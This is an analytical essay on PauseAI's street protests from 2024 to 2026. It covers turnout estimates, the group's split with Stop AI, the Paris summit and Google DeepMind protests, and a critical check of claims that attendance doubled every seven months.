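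Even if all fourteen protests went ahead and TIME was right about thirteen countries, fewer than 200 people may have protested worldwide. The two known counts add up to about 32. If each of the other twelve cities drew five people, as Brussels had in 2023, the total would be about 90. If each matched San Francisco's turnout, it would be about 175, which is probably too high because few other cities have an AI safety community like San Francisco's.

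A PauseAI volunteer who adds a city to the event page and stands outside a ministry with two friends can add a whole country to the total. Between October and May, the number of cities rose from at most nine to fourteen, while turnout in San Francisco fell by more than half. So PauseAI had found organisers in more places, an achievement for a year-old group, but there is no sign that each organiser could bring more people.

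DailyAI doubted that placards and leaflets would be enough. Its writer thought that protests had worked against genetically modified food, nuclear weapons and climate change, but that world leaders accept those dangers more widely than those of AI. People were also excited about what AI could already do for them. PauseAI argued, in a post the article quotes, that AGI "is not inevitable" because it requires engineers on million-dollar pay, a working supply chain for the most complex hardware, and a public that lets companies gamble with its future. Governments or voters could in principle withhold each of these, but the post did not explain how a protest by a dozen people would persuade them to.

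### Sit-ins and the break with Stop AI

Some members wanted to do more than stand outside with placards. Reynolds described an argument within PauseAI over tactics, including the idea of holding sit-ins at AI companies. Twenty people protesting lawfully are easy to ignore, but if they sat in a doorway, they could stop a company's staff from getting to work and would probably get on the news.

PauseAI decided against it. PauseAI already asked protesters to accept a code of conduct that required them to obey the law, and PauseAI US enforced a similar rule in San Francisco. The fullest explanation is a statement from November 2025, which a forum post reprinted with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* (2025). According to the statement, Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and stopping people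 from leaving. PauseAI US's leaders refused, and the two men founded Stop AI. Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

PauseAI US had good reason to stress its distance from Stop AI both times. It published the statement after a report that someone associated with Stop AI had threatened OpenAI's employees. Elmore spoke to Fortune after a man who had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server attacked Altman's home. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But other evidence supports her account of the split. Reynolds reported the dispute in 2024, long before either incident, and by October Stop AI was planning the kind of protest that PauseAI US says it had refused to allow. The break must have come after 12 February, when Elmore and Kirchner protested together, and before Stop AI planned that protest.

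In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a Stop AI organiser announced a sit-in on 21 October at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office. The plan came with the claim that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser personally expected a barricade to be a nuisance to OpenAI and to draw public attention, but thought that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. Stop AI members later blocked OpenAI's doors, and in February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of its Mission Bay office.

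PauseAI and Stop AI both say they are committed to non-violence, but they disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI US plans its protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site. It turns away signs with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. These rules prevent it from holding a sit-in in a doorway, even though sit-ins are a traditional non-violent tactic.

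The two groups also have different goals. Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, whereas PauseAI would allow training to resume once developers can show that it is safe. But PauseAI accepts in its proposal that this might never happen, so the two goals are closer than they sound.

Neither side had much evidence about which tactic works better for this cause. PauseAI wanted meetings with politicians, and arrests could have made those harder to get. It also needed people who had never protested before, many of whom would not risk a criminal record. But its lawful protest at OpenAI in May drew only about a dozen people, which does not show that obeying the law attracted many moderates. Newspapers and passers-by could easily confuse the two groups because of their similar names, so Stop AI's tactics probably did PauseAI some harm anyway.

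### London, 21 November

The third protest of 2024 was also about a meeting between governments, though a more technical one. At the Seoul summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had announced an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The United States arranged to host the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November. PauseAI (2024) gave this background on a sign-up page for a protest at the University of Victoria in Canada.

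PauseAI called a protest in London for Thursday 21 November at 4:30 pm, with the slogan "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". It wanted the treaty to pause frontier AI development "until proof of safety". On the event page, PauseAI argued that developers know how to train AI systems but cannot interpret the algorithms inside them, and have no rigorous guarantee that they can control the systems. It also argued that governments have no mechanisms to make sure that everyone benefits from a technology that could cause mass unemployment or put power in the hands of a few companies. The protest was to last an hour, after which everyone would go to the Red Lion, a pub on Parliament Street.

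PauseAI called the San Francisco meeting "the next AI safety summit", which made it sound more powerful than it was. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park was in Paris, three months later. Officials from testing institutes could agree on how to evaluate models, but they very probably lacked the authority to negotiate a treaty. The slogan made some sense as a request to the British government, since ministers could have raised the idea through other channels, but the San Francisco meeting was bound to fail if judged by it.

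No report or head count from the London protest is known. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the chapter's leader wrote that its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when he began spending most of his time on the chapter, around spring 2025. That limit covers every London protest in 2023 and 2024. His protest figures are generally the largest number present at one time, so slightly more people may have attended in total.

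PauseAI advertised the November protest as international, but the only evidence of it outside London is event pages. These give the University of Victoria and the harbour on Skopelos, a small Greek island, as planned locations, but there is no confirmation that anyone protested at either. PauseAI's *Pause AI & Stop AGI International Protest! Greece* (2024) opens with a quotation from Martin Luther King and complains of technology that "supercharges inequality". Its tone is closer to a local activist's manifesto than to PauseAI's proposal, and the "Stop AGI" in its title shows that volunteers did not always keep to the distinctions their leaders drew. PauseAI's list of milestones omits the November protest, going from May 2024 to February 2025.

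There may have been other protests in 2024 that PauseAI did not list. WIRED mentioned demonstrations by Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI over about two years outside the San Francisco offices of several AI companies, including Anthropic, but did not give dates or turnout for most of them.

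## The protests of 2025, at the Paris summit and Google DeepMind

PauseAI held two main protests in 2025. In February, small groups in many countries objected to the agenda of the government summit in Paris. A larger crowd gathered in one city in June to protest how Google DeepMind had reported its safety tests.

### Why PauseAI objected to the Paris summit

France had agreed to host a summit in November 2024 but postponed it to 10 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI complained that the new name, "AI Action Summit", dropped the "all-important" focus on safety. The American think tank CSIS similarly wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the new name showed the hosts had moved from an exclusive focus on safety to promoting the adoption of AI.

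PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists the summit agenda's five themes as public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of the five tracks, but none has that name. The safety track was probably "trust in AI", though some safety questions would also fit under global governance.

PauseAI also objected to Anne Bouverot, who led the summit. She had dismissed "alarmist discourse" about AI and compared it to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. PauseAI already thought the summit was increasingly unlikely to lead to the regulation the group wanted.

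Local organisers in London and Melbourne made the more serious accusation that the summit's French organisers had given in to lobbying, but neither event page offers any evidence. PauseAI's central page says only that the agenda gave very little time to safety.

The demands also differed from place to place. On its central page, PauseAI asked delegates to work towards treaties on the most serious risks, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share what each country had learned. These steps could lead to a pause but would not themselves impose one. Joep Meindertsma was more direct with the Melbourne newspaper The Age. Its article *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) reported a demand for a treaty to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Brazzaville, the organiser wanted an immediate suspension of AI development, without mentioning model size, and strict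 rules on AI use in the Republic of Congo.

### Eighteen planned locations

PauseAI listed 18 planned locations in 16 countries for 7 to 11 February, compared with the 14 cities reported in May 2024. Three were in Norway and three in Central Africa. San Francisco, where people had protested on both earlier international protest days, was not on the list.

London is the only location where a known press report confirms turnout. Valentine Jones reported a crowd of around 20 in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. Joseph Miller told her that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". He wanted Britain to lead, since its AI safety institute was the largest in the world. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Britain and the United States then refused to sign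 the summit's agreement, which promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI.

About 20 people had also come to the London protest in May 2024, so turnout there had not grown in nine months. In the comments under *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller called the February figure a "genuine anomaly". He said he had been busy and had put far less work than usual into organising the protest, and that attendance always depends heavily on that work. This is believable, but it means London's turnout depended on how much time Miller had as well as how worried Londoners were.

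In a copy saved before the protest, the London event page, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, listed seven people as going. If Valentine Jones's estimate is right, almost three times as many came.

The Melbourne figure is easier to misread. Organisers planned to meet outside the State Library at 2 pm on Saturday 8 February. The day before, they told Swan that a dozen supporters had registered and that they hoped for more. The event page, PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia*, now reads "13 Went", about one more than had registered the day before. This may be a count of registrations rather than attendance, because Luma seems to change "going" to "went" once the date has passed, whether or not anyone has checked who came.

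The Brazzaville page supports this reading. One copy of Mianguila's *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville* lists 17 people as having gone and another lists 16, though both copies date from after the event. The difference suggests that the page counts registrations, which people can withdraw later, rather than attendance. Neither number shows how many people, if any, protested in Brazzaville.

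Five other cities have an event page or an invitation but no turnout count. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* gives the Puck Building in Manhattan as the meeting place and links to further sessions on the Monday and Tuesday. PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* uses much of the same text. Both include an appeal to the people at the summit to be "the adults in the room", the phrase PauseAI had used before the Seoul summit. Jacobsen's *AI-Safety Protest Berlin* gives a street address and a shorter version of the central demands. The organiser in Copenhagen promised printed signs and a restaurant dinner, and called the event the city's second PauseAI protest, so at least one earlier protest probably took place there, perhaps the one planned for October 2023.

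According to *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)*, the protest in Victoria would begin with pizza, sign-making and a group photograph. A silent candlelit vigil would follow for anyone who felt that the future was under threat, whether from AI, climate disaster, capitalism, communism, asteroids or aliens. Because the vigil was open to people worried about things other than AI, its turnout would have been poor evidence of support for a pause.

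| Location | Evidence | Number |
|---|---|---|
| London | local press report; event page | about 20 present; 7 registered in an earlier copy |
| Melbourne | press preview; event page | 13 registrations |
| Brazzaville | event page | 16 or 17 registrations |
| New York, Victoria, Berlin, Stockholm, Copenhagen | event page or invitation | none |
| Paris, Brussels, Prague, Oslo, Kristiansand, Trondheim, Kinshasa, N'Djaména | PauseAI's list | none |
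| Zürich, Milan | PauseAI's list, with details still to come | none |
| Kenya | PauseAI's later summary only | none |

There is no known press report of the protest in Paris itself, the only one that delegates might have walked past. It may still have happened. Journalists in Paris that week were covering presidents and prime ministers, and a small protest could easily have gone unreported.

PauseAI's later summary of the February protests includes Kenya, which was not on the list of planned locations. In an appeal for money to furnish an office in Nairobi, Pause AI Kenya says it began its activities in February 2025 but does not mention a protest that month. The new group could have joined late, since PauseAI's page invited people to add their cities, or PauseAI could have mistaken the chapter's founding for a protest. Kenya should be left out of the count unless a photograph, a location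 or a participant's account turns up.

### What Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI's next big protest was about a promise made at the previous summit. Google was one of the companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. No country enforces them, as PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges. PauseAI based its case on two of them:

- **Commitment I:** companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate".
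- **Commitment VIII:** companies explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they evaluated safety. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information without enough benefit to society to justify it. According to Nolan and Kahn, the companies were still supposed to share those details with their home government, which for Google is the United States.

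In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time. The dispute was about when Google published the model card, a document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model.

- **25 March:** Google made an "Experimental" version free for anyone to use, and published nothing about safety testing.
- **2 April:** a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
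- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental.
- **16 April:** Google released a "Preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, and published a model card. It did not mention external testing.
- **28 April:** Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card, without naming them.
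- **Late June:** Google published a longer report.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), which covers a letter that 60 British politicians signed that August, reports that the April model card had six pages. The card came out 22 days after the public could first use the model, which PauseAI rounded up to "almost a month".

### Whether Google broke a promise

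PauseAI's strongest argument concerned the eighth commitment. Fortune asked Google directly whether it had submitted the model for evaluation to AISI or the American institute, and Google did not answer. The commitment includes the words "if at all", so a company may leave governments out, but it has to say so. PauseAI therefore called Google's silence an explicit violation.

Nolan and Kahn wrote, more cautiously, that Google was "potentially" in violation. The commitment sets no deadline for an explanation and does not require companies to give one to reporters. But the lack of a deadline was a weak excuse by the end of June, three months after the release, when PauseAI still could not find an explanation in any of Google's technical reports.

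The case on the first commitment was weaker. Companies agreed under it to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. The commitment does not require them to publish the results by release day, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives them room to decide how much external evidence to use. PauseAI seems to have recognised this, since it accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment.

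PauseAI had earlier made a stronger claim. On the protest's event page, as saved on 21 June, it said Google had pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release. A later version says Google had pledged to consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate". The correction made the page more accurate, but the stronger claim still reached the press. In a preview of the protest on 27 June, Foot wrote that, according to PauseAI, companies had promised to let independent bodies test models before release.

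The complaint about the late report fits a pledge Google made at the White House in July 2023 better than it fits the Seoul commitments. Google promised then to publish reports on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to Nolan and Kahn, these reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. PauseAI mentioned this pledge on its protest page but put the Seoul commitments first. The Seoul commitments were a more natural subject for a protest in London because Britain had co-hosted the summit. PauseAI also argued that letting Google ignore them would damage the legitimacy of the summits, on which its plan for a treaty depended.

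Google's main defence was that the earlier release was "experimental". If an experimental release is not a deployment, Google published its first model card on the day it properly released the model. But commitments would mean little if a company could avoid them by changing a release's label. Anyone could use the experimental version for free, and millions of people can misuse a model whatever its developer calls it.

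A Google DeepMind spokesperson later told Foot that the company was committed to developing AI safely and would continue to "evolve" its testing and reporting. Loubser received the same statement for an article published after the protest. The statement did not address the argument, name the outside testers or say whether a government was among them.

Other companies also fell short. Nolan and Kahn reported that OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks late, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. OpenAI also said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, because it did not consider the model a frontier model. PauseAI had a practical reason to choose Google, since Google DeepMind is based in London, where PauseAI has the most members.

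### The mock trial and the three demands

Protesters met in Granary Square in King's Cross on Monday 30 June, with the start planned for about 5.30 pm. Outside Google DeepMind's offices in nearby Handyside Street, they staged a mock trial over the promises Google had made in Seoul. The format suited the protest because the complaint involved dates and documents that would not fit on a placard. It also gave the press something to describe, and the Islington Tribune mentioned the trial in the line below its headline.

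PauseAI made three demands:

1. Google should define "deployment" as the moment when the public can use a model.
2. It should commit to a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. It should say, for every release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and exactly when.

PauseAI's demands went slightly beyond the commitments it quoted, though it said it was only asking Google to honour existing promises. The quoted commitments do not mention publication timelines or the exact dates of tests. The demands would have made a loosely worded promise much easier for outsiders to check.

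Like the earlier demands on Meta and OpenAI, these would not have slowed the training of larger models. PauseAI said it was starting with something smaller than a moratorium because companies that could ignore safety commitments while the risks were fairly low would be harder to hold to anything later. It accepted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that competition between companies would get worse as models became more powerful.

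The argument depends on whether good reporting habits would survive that competition. A company might publish every report on time and still refuse to stop training when a report contained bad news. However, governments could not enforce a pause without knowing what companies were building and who had tested it, so better reporting would help them either way.

The people Loubser interviewed mostly talked about other things. Louis Bergman, who lobbies Congress on AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, told her that AI would kill everyone unless governments regulated it soon. He wanted AI companies to face the same rules as a meat packer or a hairdresser. He also said nobody was looking at the models before release. That was an overstatement, since Google was testing its own models and had given earlier versions of Gemini to AISI. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, wanted to remind Google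 that people were paying attention even if politicians were not. She also expected AI to take jobs from call-centre workers, supermarket staff and law graduates.

Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, called human extinction an "incredibly likely scenario" if anyone built the technology without knowing how to control it. In February, Meindertsma had asked leaders to act on the "small chance" that things could go very wrong very soon. The two statements are compatible, because Bibby was describing what would happen if someone built such a system, while Meindertsma was talking about the near future. But a casual newspaper reader might reasonably have wondered how worried PauseAI was.

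### How many came to Google DeepMind

Before the protest, PauseAI said it would be its biggest yet, "with more than 100 attendees", and Foot reported the same expectation. The forecast was probably based on the event page, which showed 100 registrations on 21 June and later 129.

*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a survey of protests on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most specific attendance estimate, about 60, but cites no source. It also says that PauseAI was not specifically in favour of a moratorium, although the group had called for one since its first picket. This error may reflect limited knowledge of PauseAI. Eight months after the protest, MIT Technology Review (2026) put the crowd at "a few dozen" in an article about a different march.

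| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | PauseAI, before the protest | forecast |
| 100, later 129 | event page | registrations |
| About 60 | *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* | attendance estimate, source unknown |
| "A few dozen" | MIT Technology Review | attendance estimate, published in March 2026 |

About 60 people is a reasonable estimate of the turnout. "A few dozen" normally means between 30 and 60, so the two estimates can both be right. A turnout of 60 would also have made this the largest London protest so far, since the previous record was below 50. Attendance can't be calculated from PauseAI's registrations using a fixed ratio. With 60 people, just under half of those who registered would have come, but in February London's turnout was almost three times the number registered in the saved copy of its event page.

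### PauseCon London

The protest came at the end of PauseCon London, PauseAI's first conference, which PauseAI UK ran in Shoreditch on 28 and 29 June on behalf of PauseAI Global. Volunteers trained in community building, social media strategy and digital organising, and heard guest speakers. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* lists David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, among the speakers. Tara Steele, who had joined the London protest in May 2024 as a freelance writer, was now director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance.

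According to Miller, around 60 volunteers from around the world attended the conference. The event page shows that 96 "went", but that is probably the number who registered, as it was in Melbourne. PauseAI UK offered accommodation for up to 50 people, so it must have expected many from outside London.

About 60 people attended the conference, and about 60 protested the next day. Nobody is known to have counted how many did both, but PauseAI UK had planned the two events together. It promised on the conference page to use "having so many of us together in one place" to hold its biggest protest. Miller later said that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, and that organisers can then ask them to register for the protest.

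The London crowd roughly tripled between February and June, in less than five months, but the comparison is misleading because PauseAI spread its February protests across many cities and gathered volunteers from several countries in London in June. The June protest is good evidence that PauseAI could organise its existing supporters, but weaker evidence that more Londoners wanted to join.

The conference may have achieved more than the protest. Miller says it gave the German chapter "renewed purpose" before its petition, which 150 German professors signed. He also says it inspired a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the next PauseCon in Brussels. Coeurnelle's funding makes that link more direct than the one to the petition, which the German chapter might have organised anyway.

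### The rest of 2025

PauseAI UK does not seem to have held another large street protest that year. Miller's list of its activities after June includes a book launch party and events in Parliament. The next protest on the list is the London march of February 2026.

PauseAI may have planned an earlier protest in Belgium. Its *PauseCon Brussels 2025* advertised a conference ending in "a large protest at the EU" and listed four people as going. Miller dates PauseCon Brussels to February 2026, so the organisers probably postponed it. There is no evidence of a protest in Brussels in late 2025.

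In the United States, PauseAI's best-documented campaigning that summer was by phone. Senator Ted Cruz had proposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The Effective Altruism Forum survey lists PauseAI and Encode Justice, a youth campaign on AI, among the groups that organised volunteer phone banks against it. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. The survey attributes most of the work to higher-level lobbying. Given the margin, the phone banks are unlikely to have decided the vote. American chapters may also have held small, unreported protests later in the year.

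In September, Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*. He was already facing trial for chaining the doors of OpenAI's office. His protest inspired Denys Sheremet, aged 25, who stopped eating outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* reported that Michaël Trazzi joined Sheremet briefly and stopped on medical advice.

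The hunger strikers acted as individuals, and Miller does not include the strikes among PauseAI UK's activities. The strikes are easy to confuse with PauseAI's campaign, however, because there were links between them. Sheremet chose the company that PauseAI had protested against in June and also wanted a pause on frontier AI. Trazzi is a filmmaker, and the following month PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of his documentary about a Californian AI bill.

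## How many people came and how many joined

London is the only city with enough head counts to compare PauseAI's turnout over several years. Crowds there grew, mostly after spring 2025, but the rate of growth depends heavily on which protests the comparison includes and on how many people at the largest protest came for PauseAI. It is much harder to tell how many people joined the organisation, or whether they joined because of the protests.

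### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison of turnout between dates requires attendance counts from the same city and the same kind of source. A crowd of 35 would be less surprising in San Francisco, which has a large AI safety community, than in Melbourne.

PauseAI's event pages give exact registration counts, but the counts depend on when the page was saved. For the London march of February 2026, one saved copy of the sign-up page listed 24 people as going and another listed 92. A commenter under *One year of PauseAI UK* later gave the total as 227. Comparing the 24 with the 129 registrations for the June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind would suggest that interest had collapsed, but the February crowd was several times larger than the June one.

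It is harder to compare figures from the same kind of source, because reporters made the London estimates for May 2024 and February 2025, while the 2026 figures come mainly from organisers. Both kinds of figure still measure roughly the same thing, since Joseph Miller gives peak crowds in *One year of PauseAI UK*, and a reporter who counts heads also gets the number present at one moment.

| Date | London protest | People present | Who made the estimate |
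|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Picket at Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller, one of the two, looking back |
| 13 May 2024 | Science and technology department | about 20 | two reporters |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | about 20 | one reporter |
| 30 June 2025 | Mock trial at Google DeepMind | about 60 | a forum survey that cites no source |
| 28 February 2026 | March through King's Cross, with other groups | about 300 at the peak | organisers; a press report agrees |
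| 28 February 2026 | The same march plus an assembly, over the whole day | 500 | Pull the Plug, the co-organiser |

The June 2025 figure is the least reliable. The commenter read "closer to 75" off a chart in Miller's post, but then used 40 for what seems to be the same protest, and warned that the comment might contain errors. The May 2024 figure is more reliable, though it rests on only two counts. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) also gives "20 or so people", but this is TIME's wording and probably TIME's count.

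### The march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI is already causing. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names the group's founders as Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI develops.

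The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google. They wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so the demand mattered most for OpenAI and Anthropic.

PauseAI's press release put the crowd at "more than 300". Transformer gave 300 as the peak, and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. One participant, who disliked most of the speeches and had little reason to inflate the count, also guessed 300, with a likely range of 200 to 500. Miller calls the number "highly uncertain", because the crowd was too large to see all at once. The figure of 500 may well be right too, but it can't be compared with the earlier protests because nobody made an all-day count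 for them.

A reasonable middle estimate is that 150 of the 300 marchers came with PauseAI, though none of the shares reported here is very reliable. Miller wrote in his post that PauseAI and its partner, Pull the Plug, came in equal numbers. He later called 150 a slight underestimate, because more people had registered through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both. Another participant guessed from sign-ups and from looking around that there were about three Pull the Plug supporters for each PauseAI supporter, which would put PauseAI's share at 75. About half the placards were in PauseAI's style and a third in Pull the Plug's, but this is weak evidence because organisers were handing them out at the start.

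Even the count of 150 includes people who came with concerns other than a pause on training frontier models. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who were angry that AI companies had copied their work, and a musician who wanted a licence scheme for legitimate uses. Many people talked about data centres and water. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march.

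Matilda da Rui, PauseAI UK's deputy director, and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, wrote in their mid-2026 funding appeal that people who came because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask" at the assembly. One participant's account gives little sign that attendees united behind PauseAI's demand. Three of the people at his table were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things, while another table had agreed that WhatsApp users should be able to hide the AI button. In the closing summary, extinction came first in a long list. He admits that he had mostly stopped listening by then, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

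### Testing the seven-month doubling

Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled about every seven months since the chapter began. Attendance grew from 20 to 300 between two protests 21.5 months apart, which is about 3.9 doublings (log₂ 15), or one about every 5.5 months.

| From | To | Growth | Months between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, May 2024 | 300, February 2026 (whole march) | ×15 | 21.5 | 5.5 months |
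| 20, May 2024 | 150, February 2026 (half the march) | ×7.5 | 21.5 | 7.4 months |
| 20, May 2024 | 75, February 2026 (a quarter of the march) | ×3.75 | 21.5 | 11.3 months |
| 20, May 2024 | 60, June 2025 | ×3 | 13.6 | 8.6 months |
| 20, May 2024 | 20, February 2025 | none | 8.9 | no doubling |

A doubling time of seven months is therefore believable if half the marchers were from PauseAI. But Miller may have calculated it differently. The commenter who read his chart saw about the same turnout in November 2023 as in May 2024. If 20 people came at the start of that November, turnout took 28 months to grow to the full 300, a doubling time of 7.1 months. Counting only half the marchers would give 9.6 months.

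If turnout had doubled every seven months from 20 people in May 2024, it would have reached 48 in February 2025, 77 in June 2025 and about 168 in February 2026. The estimates for those dates are 20, 60 and 150. The prediction is fairly close for February 2026 but far off for February 2025, when the London crowd was no larger than nine months earlier. The February 2025 turnout also contradicts Miller's statement in the press release for the march, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

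With so few data points, small counting errors change the estimated doubling time a lot. If 25 people came in May 2024 and PauseAI made up half of a 200-person march in February 2026, the doubling time is almost 11 months. If 15 came in 2024 and PauseAI's half of the march was 250, it is just over 5 months. Starting from the two men of May 2023 would make the estimate even less reliable, because a third person would have raised that count by half.

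The choice of events is a bigger problem. The series consists of the chapter's larger protests and leaves out some whose turnout nobody recorded, such as the one in November 2024. Miller had little time to organise the February 2025 protest, but organisers put unusual effort into the later ones. The June 2025 protest came at the end of PauseCon London, a conference that had brought in volunteers from several countries. The February 2026 march had a partner with its own supporters and sign-up page. PauseAI had also just held a conference in Brussels, apparently in the same week, and some attendees may have travelled on to London.

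The crowds grew only after Miller began spending most of his time on the chapter, around spring 2025, so the increase could be due to his organising as much as to growing public concern.

Miller himself favours the explanation that the public is becoming more worried. He suggests that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, so more of them become concerned as AI improves. This is a plausible reason for growth, but it does not predict a fixed doubling time. If the evidence grew at a steady pace, the number of concerned people would multiply quickly at first and then more slowly. For the doubling time to stay fixed, AI capabilities would have to keep accelerating and a constant share of concerned people would have to attend protests.

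PauseAI's sign-ups, which leave out Pull the Plug, give a rough check on the growth in attendance. They rose from 129 for the June 2025 protest to 227 for the march eight months later, a rate at which they would double in almost ten months. Miller says the sign-ups show "a similar trend" to attendance, but they grew more slowly than his headline figure.

When the commenter raised several of these objections, Miller called them "basically valid". He said he had not meant people to take the specific figure of seven months seriously, and that his main point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. The London counts support this weaker claim, at least from early 2025.

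Later protests provide only weak further evidence. Miller had hoped to hold a protest at least twice as large as the February march. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both put the crowd at "hundreds". The only known specific figure, about 1,000, comes from the Russian state news agency TASS. A regional site relayed it in what appears to be a report of the same march (Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*).

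If turnout doubled every seven months, the November march would draw about 720 people, counting from all 300 February marchers, or about 360, counting from PauseAI's half. "Hundreds" fits both figures, and 1,000 would exceed both. In one respect the November march is a better measure of PauseAI's own support than the February one, because Pull the Plug was organising a separate march, which *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* dates to 5 December. But there was a run of alarming AI news between February and November, so a large crowd would not show that PauseAI had been growing at a steady rate.

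The curve is also unreliable for predicting turnout far into the future. One of Miller's scenarios for success ends with a million people marching in Westminster. A crowd of 300 that doubled every seven months would take almost seven years to reach that size, but Miller expects an AI catastrophe to cause most of the increase.

### Whether other cities grew

San Francisco is the only other city with more than one usable estimate, and its crowds shrank. Protests there drew 30 to 40 people in October 2023, "dozens" in February 2024 and about a dozen on a Monday morning that May. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, so its turnout is a poor guide to how PauseAI Global's chapters were doing.

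Miller says London has consistently had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. He takes this as some evidence that his chapter has had an effect, though he admits there are "a million confounders". The known counts do not support his claim for the first year, and London took a clear lead only later. San Francisco's protests drew 30 to 40 people in October 2023 and "dozens" the following February, both probably more than the 20 or so who came in London in May 2024.

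The other cities have at most one figure each. Brussels had five protesters in May 2023, and no later count is known. The figures for Melbourne and Brazzaville are registrations. A post by the journalist Garrison Lovely confirms that a protest took place outside Microsoft's offices in New York in May 2024. He wrote that most passers-by ignored it and that those who engaged were supportive, but he did not say how many people protested. ReadWrite reproduced his post and one from PauseAI that put the day's total at 14 cities in 12 countries, one country fewer than TIME reported.

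The number of planned protest locations did grow, from at most nine in October 2023 to 14 in May 2024 and 18 in February 2025.

### What PauseAI says about its membership

In their appeal, Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups by mid-2026 and that about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. They also say that the French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and had started ten local groups since December. No comparable monthly figure for applications is known for 2023, 2024 or 2025, the years of the international protest days, so it is impossible to say how much applications rose during that period.

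Most of PauseAI's geographical spread had happened by early 2025. It claimed protests in a dozen countries in 2024 and listed planned protests in 16 in February 2025. A year later, in its press release for the London march, it said it was active in "more than 14 countries". By October 2026 it was a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. These counts are not all comparable, because one person can plan a protest, while a national group should be sturdier. Later growth, if there was much, must have been inside the groups.

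Applying to join also does not make someone an active volunteer. Miller estimated in a comment under his post that PauseAI UK had about 20 people who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. This is the most informative membership figure available for any chapter because it separates people by what they do. It also roughly matches the middle estimate of PauseAI's share of the February march. In one scenario Miller hopes for, Britain has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers.

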